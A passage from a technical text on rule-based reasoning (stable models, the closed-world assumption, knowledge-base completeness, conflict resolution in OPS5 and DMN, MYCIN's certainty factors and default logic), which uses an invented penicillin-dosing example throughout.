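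Negative conditions can also refer to each other in a circle:

- p if not q
- q if not p

An engine that tries to prove p first finds no proof of q, so it concludes p, which blocks q. If it tries q first, it concludes q instead. Reiter considered this dependence on order unacceptable in any theory of default rules, which hold unless contrary information turns up. Clark's completion of the pair is p ↔ ¬q, which means that exactly one of p and q is true but doesn't determine which.

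Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz made this kind of result precise in 1988 with the idea of a stable model, a set of basic statements that the rules reproduce exactly. To test a candidate set, we delete every rule with a condition "not x" where x is in the set. We then strike out the remaining "not" conditions, since the set satisfies them, and derive whatever the simplified rules allow. The set is stable if the result is the set we started with. For the two circular rules there are four candidates:

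| Candidate set | Simplified rules | Derived statements | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | p; q | p, q | no |
| p | p | p | yes |
| q | q | q | yes |
| p, q | none | none | no |

A medical rule base might contain the rules "give drug P unless the patient gets drug Q" and "give drug Q unless the patient gets drug P". These rules have two stable models, one in which the patient gets only P and one in which the patient gets only Q, and there is no way to choose between them. Each rule looks sensible on its own, and no patient data are missing. The ambiguity arises because the system treats missing conclusions as false.

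Whether that is a defect depends on the task. In answer set programming, programmers write rules so that each stable model is one solution to a problem. There are 92 ways to place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, and the program for this puzzle has 92 stable models. A physician who wants one recommendation has less use for several models. The rule "a if not a" is worse, since it has no stable model and its completion is a contradiction. *Complete Knowledge Assumption* gives a test that excludes all these cases. If we can number the statements so that every condition has a lower number than the conclusion it supports, the completion is consistent and determines whether each basic statement is true or false. R1, R4 and R5 pass this test.

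### Timetables and medical histories

Treating a missing fact as false can give an answer that is consistent but wrong about the world. Whether it is safe depends on how the data was collected. An airline knows which flights it operates, and it publishes its timetable for people who will assume that an unlisted flight doesn't exist. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) adds the examples of a company's list of employees, student enrolment and membership of major sports leagues. Nobody becomes a student without formally signing up, and signing up also creates the entry in the data.

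An allergy appears in a patient's record only if the patient has had a reaction, somebody asked about it, the patient remembered it, and somebody entered the answer in the right field. A blank field can mean that the patient has no allergy or that one of these things did not happen.

A convention can make missing entries informative. In the textbook's model of household wiring, users mention only the switches that are up, and the system infers that all the others are down. This saves typing, but it works only if users have checked every switch they leave out. If a clinic used a similar convention for allergies, it couldn't tell a patient who said no from one whose nurse skipped the question, which is a good reason to have a separate entry for "asked, none known".

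An example from John McCarthy shows the same difference. A school bus may cross the railway tracks if no train is approaching. With negation as failure, the rule lets the bus cross whenever the system has no information about a train, for instance because the driver has not looked. A safer rule requires knowledge that no train is coming. In 1991 Gelfond and Lifschitz let programmers combine negation as failure ("there is no proof of a train") and strong negation ("there is proof that no train is coming") in one rule. MYCIN's tests NOTSAME and THOUGHTNOT had made a similar distinction using certainty factors.

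### Declaring part of a knowledge base complete

With both kinds of negation, a programmer can apply the closed-world assumption to one relation and leave the others open. For example, the rule "the patient is not on the ward if there is no proof that the patient is on the ward" applies the assumption to the ward list but not to allergies. Database researchers do something similar with completeness statements, which declare that part of a knowledge base contains every true fact of its kind.

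Razniewski and colleagues define these statements by comparing the actual knowledge base K with an ideal one, Kⁱ, that contains every true statement about the domain. A selection σ picks out statements of one kind, for example all those about whom Marie Curie advised. K is complete for σ if

σ(K) = σ(Kⁱ)

Suppose K lists Curie's doctoral students and somebody declares the list complete. The system can then infer that she did not advise Jean Becquerel, who is not on it. Without the declaration, the system could not infer this from his absence. Some public websites already include such declarations. The film database IMDb marks some cast lists as complete, and a Wikipedia list may carry a note that it includes all of a country's Nobel laureates.

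A declared number can also show that a list is incomplete. In the survey's example, Curie received 37 awards and the knowledge base lists two. Its recall for her awards, the share of the true statements that it contains, is 2/37, or about 5.4%. If the declared number matches the number of entries and the entries are correct, the list is complete.

Where nobody has declared that the data is complete, some systems use a rule of thumb called the partial completeness assumption: if the knowledge base has at least one value for a property of a person or thing, it has them all. This works well for birthplaces, since everybody has only one, but it would be dangerous for allergies. If a patient's record listed only latex, the system would conclude that the patient can take penicillin, but if the list were empty, it would draw no conclusion. The safer basis for R1 is a statement that this patient's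 list of drug allergies is complete, with the date somebody checked it. That statement can itself be wrong, and a new reaction can make it out of date.

### How much is missing from large knowledge bases

The question matters most for knowledge bases that people and programs assemble from the web. Wikidata, the volunteer-run database behind Wikipedia and its sister projects, has over 100 million items, and Razniewski and colleagues describe such knowledge bases as far from complete. They give no overall percentage, since calculating one would require comparison with an ideal knowledge base, which is not well defined for many relations. For example, Albert Einstein's hobbies included the violin, but it is unclear whether going for walks should also count. Researchers therefore estimate recall for clearly bounded classes, such as the mountains above 1,000 metres in one country.

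One method comes from biology. To estimate the number of fish in a pond, a biologist catches and marks seven, releases them, and fishes again the next day. If 40% of the new catch has marks, the seven were probably about 40% of the population, which gives roughly 17 fish. For Wikidata, researchers treat each edit as a catch. If D is the number of members of a class already in the knowledge base, n the number that editors touched in some period, and f₁ the number they touched exactly once, the estimated true size of the class is

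N = D / (1 − f₁/n)

As an invented example, suppose Wikidata lists 800 mountains of some kind, and editors worked on 100 of them in a month, 20 only once. The estimated total is 800/0.8 = 1,000, so about 200 are missing. If editors keep returning to the same entries, f₁ is small and the class is probably almost complete. In experiments on Wikidata, estimators of this kind converged to the true number for five of the eight classes tested. Razniewski and colleagues caution that such results are hard to judge because the true total is available for only a few classes.

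Other methods look for missing properties of a single person or thing. One system combines several weak signals, such as whether the person has a long Wikipedia page and whether the number of values has stopped changing between editions, and learns from examples which signals indicate that a list is complete. On nine of ten relations it reached F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) between 90% and 100%. The exception was marriage, where it still had difficulty predicting whether a person had more spouses than the knowledge base listed. These scores measure how well the system recognises complete lists, not what share of the facts is present.

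More recent work also looks for gaps without an ideal list to compare against. *SQuIREL* (2026) describes a tool called Recoin, which compares an item in Wikidata with similar items and lists the properties it probably lacks. Recoin cannot detect a property that the whole group lacks, a weakness it shares with TEIRESIAS, the companion program to MYCIN. *Filling in the Blanks?* (Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues, 2025) reviews and classifies methods for measuring content gaps in Wikidata to find kinds of gap that the existing measures overlook.

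The survey also contains no example of an incomplete entry from a real knowledge base. Whenever its authors published one in earlier work, readers filled in the missing facts and made the example obsolete.

### Which way a rule errs

Even if nobody can be sure that a record is complete, a rule's author can choose what happens when a fact is missing. For a patient with a bacterial infection, the author could write the penicillin rule as "permit unless forbidden", which allows the drug unless the record shows an allergy, or as "forbid unless permitted", which withholds the drug unless the record shows that the patient has no allergy.

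| Allergy field | Permit unless forbidden | Forbid unless permitted |
|---|---|---|
| allergic | withhold | withhold |
| not allergic | give | give |
| blank | give | withhold |

The two rules agree on every patient with a completed allergy field, so tests on complete records would not reveal the difference. Both use negation as failure, which means the engine treats a statement as false when it cannot prove it. "Permit unless forbidden" applies this to "the patient is allergic", while "forbid unless permitted" applies it to "somebody has ruled out an allergy". The danger therefore depends on which statement the engine treats as false.

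Computer security has long favoured "forbid unless permitted", under which nobody has access to a file until a rule grants it. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included this idea, under the name "fail-safe defaults", among eight design principles for protecting information in computers. They credited it to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that the designers of a large system will give some objects too little thought, and that it is safer to refuse access to those. They also argued that a fault in a mechanism that grants permission tends to lock out somebody who should have access, and that person soon complains. A fault in a mechanism that excludes people tends to let somebody in, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

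The argument applies only partly to medicine. Refusing access to a file usually causes a delay, but withholding an antibiotic from a patient with a severe infection can kill. The patient may also be too ill to complain, so the mistake is harder to notice than a locked file. For penicillin, it makes more sense to add a rule for the blank field: IF the record shows neither an allergy nor the absence of one THEN ask the patient. An unconscious patient cannot answer, so somebody still has to decide in advance whether the rule in that case should be to give the drug or withhold it.

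## When several rules apply at once

For a patient with a severe infection and impaired kidneys, R2 prescribes the full dose of penicillin and R3 prescribes half. The result depends on the type of engine. A theorem prover derives both conclusions, along with everything that follows from them. A production system fires one rule before the other, and the order can determine the dose. A decision table follows a policy its author chose. A scoring system like MYCIN's fires every relevant rule and combines the results.

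### Why a contradiction entails everything

Suppose the knowledge base also has a rule that no patient gets two different doses. A theorem prover can then reason as follows:

1. The patient gets the full dose (from R2).
2. The patient gets half the dose (from R3).
3. The patient does not get the full dose (from line 2 and the rule against two doses).
4. The patient gets the full dose or is allergic to penicillin (from line 1, because "A or B" is true whenever A is).
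5. The patient is allergic to penicillin (from lines 3 and 4).

The proof would still work if we replaced the allergy with any other statement, including "the patient is not allergic to penicillin". The definition of entailment gives the same result, because no situation makes this knowledge base true, so none can be a counterexample. If the knowledge base covers a whole hospital, a contradiction about one patient's dose makes every statement about every other patient provable.

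The rules can be in use for a long time before they produce a contradiction. Zhang and Luqi (1999), in *Approximate declarative semantics for rule base anomalies*, give an example with the rules "if A then D" and "if B then not D". The knowledge base is consistent until somebody enters a fact that lets the engine derive both A and B. Likewise, R2 and R3 cause no contradiction until a patient has both conditions.

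### Answers that survive every repair

In 1970 the philosophers Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor described a way to reason from inconsistent premises without accepting every statement. A maximal consistent part of a knowledge base is a set of its statements that is consistent but would become inconsistent if we added any of the others. In the cautious version of the method, we accept only what every maximal consistent part entails.

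The contradiction about the dose needs five statements. If we leave out any one of them, the other four are consistent, so there are five maximal consistent parts:

| Statement left out | What follows about the dose |
|---|---|
| the infection is severe | half |
| the kidneys are impaired | full |
| R2 | half |
| R3 | full |
| no patient gets two different doses | full and half |

Neither dose follows in every row, so the system recommends neither, but it accepts "full or half". The allergy no longer follows. Facts not involved in the contradiction, such as "the infection is bacterial", belong to all five parts, so the system keeps them.

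One drawback is that "the infection is severe" is no longer among the conclusions, although nobody disputed it. To prevent this, someone can mark the two facts and the rule against two doses as fixed. Then only R2 or R3 can be left out, and "the infection is severe" is kept. This assumes that the facts are more reliable than the rules. If the kidney result belongs to another patient, the method will keep the false fact and discard a good rule.

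Databases usually get the opposite treatment, in which the rules stay fixed and the data may change. Marcelo Arenas, Leopoldo Bertossi and Jan Chomicki set out this approach in 1999. They define a repair as a consistent database that differs from the actual one as little as possible. The consistent answers to a query Q on a database D are those that Q gets from every repair:

⋂ { Q(D′) : D′ is a repair of D }

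This has the same form as the definition of certain answers for an incomplete table, with repairs in place of completions. Suppose Ann's record has two weights, 60 kg and 80 kg, and a rule allows only one. Each repair keeps one of them. "What does Ann weigh?" has no consistent answer, but the consistent answer to "Does Ann weigh more than 50 kg?" is yes. That answer is wrong if Ann actually weighs 45 kg. Like the number of completions, the number of repairs doubles with every such record.

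These methods stop a local contradiction from affecting unrelated questions. But if the answer is "full or half", a nurse who has to give a dose now still doesn't know which one to give.

### Conflict resolution in a production system

A production system keeps its current facts in a working memory and changes them by firing one rule at a time. It avoids the logical explosion because it does not treat its rules as statements that must all be true together. In the kind of system that Zhang and Luqi describe, a rule that concludes "not D" removes D from the working memory. If another rule adds D afterwards, D stays. The same initial facts can therefore lead to different results, depending on the order the rules fire in.

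The conflict set contains every rule instantiation that could fire at a given moment. An instantiation pairs a rule with the particular facts that satisfy its conditions, so if three patients have severe infections, R2 has three instantiations. Conflict resolution is the procedure that selects one instantiation from the conflict set.

OPS5, the language in which engineers wrote later versions of DEC's XCON, has a standard strategy called LEX. It applies these criteria in order:

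1. **No repetition.** LEX discards instantiations that have already fired, so a rule cannot fire forever on the same facts.
2. **Recency.** Every fact has a time tag that shows when it entered the working memory. LEX compares the newest fact in each instantiation, then the next newest, and so on. If one instantiation runs out of facts while the others are still level, the longer one wins.
3. **Specificity.** If there is still a tie, LEX prefers the rule whose conditions contain more tests.
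4. **Arbitrary choice.** If that doesn't settle it, the engine just picks one.

Recency is useful in programming because it keeps the system working on a subtask it has just begun instead of returning to earlier work. But it is unrelated to which dose is medically right, as the penicillin example shows. Suppose we add the condition "and no dose has been set" to both R2 and R3, so that the engine sets only one dose. A clerk then enters the two facts about the patient.

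| Entered first | Entered second | Rule that fires | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| severe infection | impaired kidneys | R3 | half |
| impaired kidneys | severe infection | R2 | full |

The patient and the facts are the same in both rows. Without the added condition, both rules would fire, starting with the one that matches the newer fact. A pharmacy program that kept only the latest prescription would then end up with opposite doses in the two rows.

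A more specific rule can correct this. Suppose R6 is: IF the infection is severe AND the kidneys are impaired THEN ask a pharmacist to set the dose. R6 matches both facts, so its newest fact is as recent as that of R2 or R3, and it has a second fact to compare when they have none left. It therefore fires first whichever fact was entered first. But LEX compares recency before specificity. Suppose a crude rule prescribes the full dose for any fever when no dose has been set. If the clerk then enters a fever before the engine runs, that rule matches the newest fact and fires before R6. Time tags also record when somebody entered a fact, so last year's kidney test counts as new if the clerk enters it last.

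OPS5 has another strategy, MEA, which compares the facts that match each rule's first condition before it applies the rest of LEX. Programmers use that condition to name the current task. The order of a rule's conditions can therefore affect which rule fires, although it does not change the rule's logical meaning.

Some later engines let the author give each rule a priority number. The manual for LispWorks, a programming system with a built-in rule engine, describes a strategy that keeps only the highest-priority instantiations and then applies recency. If several remain after all the criteria, the manual doesn't specify which will fire. Giving R3 a high priority would stop the order of entry from affecting the dose, but it assumes that reducing the dose is right for every patient with both conditions. A patient with slightly impaired kidneys and a life-threatening infection might need the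 full dose.

### Hit policies and prohibitions

Decision Model and Notation (DMN), a standard for business rules from the Object Management Group, requires authors to state what should happen when several rules match. Each row of a DMN decision table is a rule, and authors specify how to handle multiple matches with a single code for the whole table, called the hit policy. The table below applies five of the hit policies to R2 and R3.

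| Hit policy | What it assumes | Result for this patient | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | no two rows match the same case | an error | the overlap may stay hidden until such a patient arrives |
| Any | rows that match together have the same output | an error | rows can agree on a wrong output |
| Priority | one ranking of the outputs suits every case | half, if it ranks above full | the other output may be right for a particular patient |
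| First | the author has put the rows in the right order | full, if R2 comes before R3 | inserting or sorting rows can change the advice |
| Collect, with addition | the outputs are amounts to be added | one and a half doses | the outputs may be alternatives |

Unique is the default, and it suits this example best because it exposes the mistake. Adding the outputs makes sense for a table of delivery charges, where a heavy parcel and a remote address each add to the price. The DMN standard discourages First because tables that use it are hard to check. To know when a row applies, a reader has to rule out every row above it.

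In rules about access to files, a prohibition often overrides a permission when both apply. This policy is "deny-overrides" in XACML, a standard language for access rules. A separate policy, "forbid unless permitted", covers requests that no rule mentions. Many systems use both, so a request succeeds only if some rule permits it and none forbids it.

Letting prohibitions override permissions assumes that wrongly granting access does more harm than wrongly refusing it, and that whoever wrote the prohibitions thought of the exceptions. For example, a hospital might let physicians on duty open the charts of patients on their ward, but forbid everyone to open a relative's chart. If a patient arrives unconscious and the only physician on duty is his cousin, the prohibition prevents her from looking up his allergies. Somebody would have to edit the prohibition itself, because it would also override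 any new permission for emergencies.

The policy's outcome also depends on whether the system has the facts that trigger a prohibition. If the hospital has no record that the two are cousins and the engine treats the missing fact as false, the prohibition does not apply and the permission stands. A default of "forbid unless permitted" does not block the access, because a rule permits it.

R2 and R3 both prescribe something, so neither overrides the other under this policy. We could reword R3 as a prohibition: IF the kidneys are impaired THEN do not give more than half the dose. This resolves the conflict by blocking the full dose, but it leaves a gap in the rules. No rule now prescribes the half dose, so the patient gets no dose at all.

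### Counting the same evidence twice

MYCIN seldom had to choose between rules. *Major Lessons from This Work* explains that the program cautiously tried every rule relevant to a goal. *Major Lessons from This Work* adds that this left little use for meta-rules, which tell an engine which other rules to try first or leave out. MYCIN combined the results with certainty factors. If two rules support the same conclusion with positive certainty factors a and b, the combined value is

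CF = a + b(1 − a)

The second rule closes a fraction b of the gap that the first left between a and 1. The order of the rules does not matter, since the formula equals a + b − ab. It works well if the rules rest on separate evidence, but a system can easily contain two rules that rest on the same evidence. Here are two invented ones:

- IF the patient reports a fever THEN the infection is severe (0.6).
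- IF the thermometer shows more than 38.5 °C THEN the infection is severe (0.6).

The patient has one fever, which the expert considers evidence of strength 0.6. If both rules about the fever fire, the combined certainty is 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.84, and a third such rule would raise it to 0.936. The formula would give the same values for separate findings, such as a fever, low blood pressure and confusion, because it uses only the numbers.

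*The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016) illustrates the problem with news of the Chernobyl disaster. Radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands of people have died make the claim much more believable, until we learn that all the reports came from one source. The certainty-factor model gives the same result before and after we learn this. It overcounts evidence that tends to occur together and undercounts evidence that tends not to.

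According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the combined value approaches 1 as rules accumulate, no matter how small their individual factors are. Two rules at 0.1 give 0.19, just below MYCIN's threshold of 0.2. A third rule at 0.1 raises the total to 0.271, even if it only repeats evidence already included in one of the others.

Splitting a rule can also change the answer. MYCIN needed three rules to express "if A or B or C then D". The three are logically equivalent to the single rule, but if each has a certainty factor of 0.6 and all three conditions are known to be true, D gets a certainty of 0.936. Carli Scott, a member of the group, found that an author could put the whole "or" inside a single condition. MYCIN then used the largest of the three certainties, and D got 0.6. The group could have made the program accept "or" rules directly, but never did because no clear need arose.

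Double counting does the most damage when there is also evidence against a conclusion. MYCIN originally added up the evidence for and against separately and subtracted one from the other. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring the evidence in favour to 0.999, and a single rule against it at 0.8 would reduce this to 0.199, just below the threshold. The group found this counterintuitive, and in about 1977 it adopted a new formula by William van Melle for factors x and y with opposite signs:

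CF = (x + y) / (1 − min(|x|, |y|))

The same evidence now gives more than 0.99. This is reasonable if the supporting rules are independent, but not if they all repeat one finding. For example, under the new formula, a fever worth 0.6 and a contrary finding worth −0.8 combine to −0.5, which is evidence against a severe infection. If two rules count the same fever, its value rises to 0.84 and the combined result becomes +0.2, which favours a severe infection.

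### Why uncertain rules are not modular

People often recommend rule-based systems because they are modular: an author can add or remove a rule without changing the others. *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 2013) argues that this confuses two properties. A rule base is syntactically modular if the program still runs after a rule is added or removed. It is semantically modular if the remaining rules also stay correct. Rules without uncertainty have both properties, unless they contradict each other. For example, if parallel lines do not intersect, adding a rule about something else will not change that.

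A certainty factor measures how much a piece of evidence E changes the belief in a hypothesis H. This can depend on what else is known, so Heckerman and Horvitz write it as CF(H, E, e), where e is the other information. Semantic modularity then requires

CF(H, E, e) = CF(H, E, ∅)

for every possible e, where ∅ stands for no other information. In other words, one number must be right in all circumstances.

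They use three urns to show how this fails. One contains only white balls, one only black balls, and one equal numbers of each. Somebody picks an urn at random and draws balls from it, putting each one back. If the first ball is black, the probability that this is the mixed urn remains 1/3, so the rule "if the ball is black, it is the mixed urn" should have a certainty factor of 0. If an earlier ball was white, a black ball proves that it is the mixed urn, so the factor should be 1. No single certainty factor is therefore right for both cases.

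For several pieces of evidence about one hypothesis, Heckerman and Horvitz show that modularity holds exactly when

p(E | H ∧ e) = p(E | H) and p(E | ¬H ∧ e) = p(E | ¬H)

so once we know whether H is true, the other evidence must tell us nothing more about E. The fever rules clearly violate this, because a patient who reports a fever is more likely to have a high temperature, however severe the infection is. The urns violate it even though the draws from any given urn are independent. "Not the mixed urn" covers both the white and the black urn, and an earlier white ball settles which of these it would be. This problem arises whenever there are more than two mutually exclusive hypotheses. MYCIN had 120 possible identities for an organism.

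The source of a belief can also matter. In an example from Heckerman, Mr. Holmes has a burglar alarm that is also sensitive to earthquakes. The model has three rules, each with a certainty factor: a radio report of an earthquake indicates an earthquake (0.9998), an earthquake indicates an alarm (0.95), and an alarm indicates a burglary (0.99). When Holmes hears of an earthquake on the radio, the model multiplies the three factors and assigns burglary a certainty factor of 0.94. The report should instead make a burglary less likely, because the earthquake explains the alarm.

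A rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary does not fix this, because it would also apply if the alarm had never sounded. Holmes would need a rule for every combination of observations, or eight rules for two neighbours' telephone calls and the radio report. Heckerman prefers a belief network, a graph that shows which statements directly influence which others and attaches probabilities to those influences. He and Edward Shortliffe, who built MYCIN, conclude in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* that belief networks overcome many of the certainty-factor model's limitations.

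### What MYCIN's builders answered and changed

The MYCIN group knew early on that its rules could interact. In his thesis, Shortliffe insisted that rule writers put dependent pieces of evidence into a single rule. In 1976 William Clancey, then a student on the project, wrote a memo about the problem, which *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reprints. He invented three rules for deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A forecast with a 20% chance of rain supports rain weakly (0.1), many clouds also support it weakly (0.1), and summer counts strongly against it (−0.9). When all three applied, the formula then in use gave −0.71. Clancey would have said 0.5, because clouds and such a forecast are unusual in summer and so mean much more then. Van Melle's later formula makes the result slightly worse, at −0.88.

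The memo came out of a dispute between Clancey and Victor Yu, who was writing rules for meningitis. Many of Yu's rules had factors such as 0.05 or 0.1, too small to reach the threshold alone but meant to reach it together. Clancey worried that some combinations would make no medical sense, and thought findings that mattered only together belonged in one rule. Yu replied that his findings were independent and that separate rules covered subtle clinical situations he would otherwise have missed. Clancey accepted that this would be enough if the findings really were independent.

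In *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, J. Barclay Adams (1976), a researcher at Massachusetts General Hospital, showed that MYCIN's rule for combining supporting evidence follows from probability theory if the pieces of evidence are independent both among all patients and among those without the disease. Adams also assumed independence among patients with the disease, which limits the numbers an expert may choose. For a disease that affects one patient in eleven, if one finding has a strength of 0.7, an independent finding can have a strength of at most about 0.04, because a larger value would push the probability of the disease above 1. MYCIN did not enforce this limit.

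Adams accepted that MYCIN performed well despite these objections, probably because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple. In 1979, Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much the exact numbers mattered by running ten meningitis cases with every certainty factor rounded to a coarser scale. With steps of 0.2, the list of likely organisms changed in three cases, but the recommended treatment never changed. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases and the treatment in three. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* attributes the stable treatments partly to drugs that work against many organisms. Most conclusions also came from a single rule, so MYCIN seldom used the combining formula.

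This is good evidence that MYCIN did not need precise numbers, but we can learn less from it about double counting. Rounding moves some factors up and others down, while double counting always exaggerates the evidence it repeats. The experiment also covered only ten cases in one field. The errors would matter more in a system where many rules bear on each conclusion, or where the user needs the single best diagnosis. *Major Lessons from This Work* acknowledges that many small pieces of evidence could raise every hypothesis's score to 0.99. Even MYCIN's scores could only sort hypotheses into rough groups, and the order within a group was unreliable.

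The group left some overlap between rules because it protected the system against missing facts. A high fever and a high white cell count both indicate how severe an infection is, so MYCIN could still judge the severity if one of them was missing. If both were recorded, however, nothing in the program stopped it from counting dependent evidence more than once. To limit this, the builders looked for overlapping rules when an expert entered a new one, put dependent findings into one rule where possible, and gave general findings less weight than specific ones. They also adjusted the certainty factors of rules that still overlapped. They called the whole solution "not entirely satisfactory".

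The two fever rules show why. If each has a factor of 0.37 instead of 0.6, they combine to 0.60 when both fire, which is the factor the expert thinks the fever should have. But if nobody has taken the patient's temperature, only the rule about the reported fever fires, and the same fever gets a factor of only 0.37.

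## When general rules compete and none has priority

Adding "AND the kidneys are not impaired" to R2 would stop it from prescribing the full dose of penicillin to patients with impaired kidneys. But the full dose may also be wrong for a premature baby, for someone who had a dose at another hospital an hour ago, and for other patients nobody has thought of yet. No rule about the world can list all its exceptions, which McCarthy called the qualification problem. Even a complete list would be of little use, because R2 could not fire until somebody had ruled out every item on it.

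According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, McCarthy suggested in 1977 that we should presume a situation has as few abnormalities as our knowledge of it allows. Over the next few years, several researchers built logics around this idea. Most of these logics have some form of default rule, which holds in normal cases and gives way to contrary information.

### Default rules and extensions

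The best-known notation comes from Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*. A default rule has three parts:

prerequisite : justification / conclusion

If we know the prerequisite, and the justification is consistent with everything else we believe, we may draw the conclusion. Reiter regards such conclusions as beliefs that later observations may overturn. Antoniou, in *A Tutorial on Default Logics*, gives the example of a rule that football organisers in Germany might follow:

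match scheduled : no snow / match takes place

The match organisers can keep preparing as long as they have no information that it will snow. Under the ordinary rule "if a match is scheduled and there is no snow, it takes place", they would first have to establish that there will be no snow, so nobody could schedule a match in winter.

An extension is one consistent set of conclusions reached by applying as many default rules as possible. Antoniou builds extensions with two lists. The In list holds the facts, the conclusions drawn so far and whatever follows from them. The Out list holds the negation of every justification used so far, and none of these statements may turn out to be true. A default applies if its prerequisite is on the In list and the negation of its justification is not. When no more defaults apply, the In list is an extension if it shares no statement with the Out list.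 Otherwise, the attempt has failed.

Take two invented defaults and a patient with a bacterial infection, a childhood rash after an antibiotic, and a blank allergy field:

- D1: bacterial infection : no allergy / give penicillin
- D2: childhood rash : allergy / allergy

Suppose we apply D1 first.

| Default applied | In list | Out list |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | infection, rash | empty |
| D1 | infection, rash, give penicillin | allergy |
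| D2 | infection, rash, give penicillin, allergy | allergy, no allergy |

"Allergy" is now on both lists, so this attempt fails. If we start with D2 instead, "allergy" goes onto the In list and D1 can no longer apply. The two lists now have no items in common, so the only extension contains the infection, the rash and the allergy, but not the penicillin. The order in which a program tries the defaults doesn't change which extensions exist, but a program that starts with D1 has to detect the failure and go back. A production system that fired D1 first would already have recommended the drug.

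Without the rash, D2 cannot apply, and D1 recommends penicillin to a patient whose allergy field is blank. Negation as failure gives the same result. Antoniou shows that defaults can also express the closed-world assumption. Each basic statement gets its own default, which concludes the statement's negation whenever that negation is consistent.

Some sets of defaults have no extension. Antoniou's example is a default that concludes "not a" if it is consistent to assume a. Applying this default contradicts its justification, but if it is not applied, its justification holds and it should have been. This cannot happen if every default is normal, meaning that its justification is the same as its conclusion.

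A harder problem arises because Reiter's definition tests each justification separately. Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, retell David Poole's example of Eric, who has broken an arm, but we do not know which. Arms are normally usable unless they are broken. We can consistently assume that the left arm is not broken, and we can consistently assume the same of the right arm. Default logic therefore has a single extension, in which both of Eric's arms are usable. A later variant, Torsten Schaub's constrained default logic, requires all the justifications to be consistent together, so it gives two extensions, each with one usable arm.

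### The Nixon diamond

Richard Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican. Suppose Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not:

- Quaker : pacifist / pacifist
- Republican : not a pacifist / not a pacifist

If we apply the Quaker default first, "pacifist" goes onto the In list and blocks the Republican default. If we apply the Republican default first, "not a pacifist" goes onto the list and blocks the Quaker default. Both attempts succeed, so there are two extensions, and the rules give no reason to prefer either. Logicians call this the Nixon diamond, after the shape of the usual diagram. R2 and R3 have the same structure if we write them as defaults and keep the rule against two different doses. One extension contains the full dose and the other contains half.

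A credulous reasoner accepts one extension. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, attribute to Reiter the view that we select an extension and reason within it until new information forces us to select another. They consider this impractical because no general procedure can isolate one extension and test what belongs to it. Reiter's procedure tests whether a statement belongs to at least one extension, but "Nixon is a pacifist" and "Nixon is not a pacifist" both pass. The choice of extension is also arbitrary. Two copies of the same program could recommend different doses for the same patient, and a physician who saw only one recommendation could not tell that the other was equally well supported.

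A sceptical reasoner accepts only what all the extensions share. This avoids favouring one side arbitrarily, but it can leave very few conclusions. Hanks and McDermott point out that in Nixon's case we keep only the two starting facts and trivial statements such as "Nixon is a pacifist or he is not". They do not consider this a fault, since it is hard to see what else a logic could conclude from these rules. In a larger example, the shared conclusions can be useful. If each dose calls for a kidney test the next day, the test belongs to both extensions, and a sceptical program can order it before anyone has chosen the dose.

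Another drawback of scepticism is that the answer "unknown" about Nixon, like a certainty factor of 0 in MYCIN, does not show whether the knowledge base has no relevant rule or two that conflict. I think it is better for a program that advises people to show both extensions and the default behind each, because a user such as a physician may know which rule to trust.

### Preferring the more specific rule

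Birds normally fly, penguins normally do not, and every penguin is a bird. If Tweety is a penguin, the prerequisites of both defaults hold, and writing the defaults in the obvious way gives two extensions, as with Nixon. Yet almost everyone agrees that Tweety does not fly. The penguin rule covers a narrower class than the bird rule, so it already reflects the fact that Tweety is a bird. Logicians call the preference for the narrower rule specificity, and Bacchus and colleagues describe it as one of the least controversial requirements for default reasoning.

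Specificity cannot settle Nixon's case because neither Quakers nor Republicans are a subset of the other. It cannot settle the dose either, since some patients with severe infections have healthy kidneys and some patients with impaired kidneys have no severe infection. R6, which refers patients with both conditions to a pharmacist, would take precedence over R2 and R3 because it is more specific, but it exists only because somebody foresaw the combination.

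The "specificity" in OPS5's LEX strategy is cruder than logical specificity, since it only counts the tests in a rule's condition. "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety is a penguin" are one test each, so they tie. Logical specificity depends on knowing that all penguins are birds.

In default logic, an author can enforce the preference by rewriting the bird rule:

bird : flies and is not a penguin / flies

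Bacchus and colleagues object that adding one default may then mean re-examining and changing all the older ones. In another of their examples, elephants normally like zookeepers but normally do not like Fred, who is a zookeeper. To stop the general rule from applying to Fred, its author has to name him in it as an exception. Default rules were supposed to make listing such exceptions unnecessary, but now they have to include them, although a rule can still apply without proof that its exceptions are absent.

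It is also unclear how much an exceptional class should inherit. Birds are normally warm-blooded, and most people would conclude that Tweety the penguin is too. But some systems treat penguins as abnormal in every respect and block all the defaults about birds. Some well-known systems cannot even apply the default that yellow things are easy to see to a yellow penguin, although penguins are not known to be exceptional among yellow things. Researchers call this the drowning problem.

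### The Yale shooting problem

In *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987), Hanks and McDermott described a conflict that can arise from a single default rule, that things normally stay as they are. Many researchers had expected such a rule to solve the frame problem, the need to write down everything each action leaves unchanged.

In their story, somebody loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a man. There are four axioms:

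1. The man is alive at the start.
2. After anybody loads the gun, it is loaded.
3. If somebody shoots while the gun is loaded, the man is dead afterwards, and the shooting is abnormal with respect to his being alive.
4. A fact that is true before an event is still true after it, unless the event is abnormal with respect to that fact.

In their notation, axiom 4 is

T(f, s) ∧ ¬AB(f, e, s) → T(f, RESULT(e, s))

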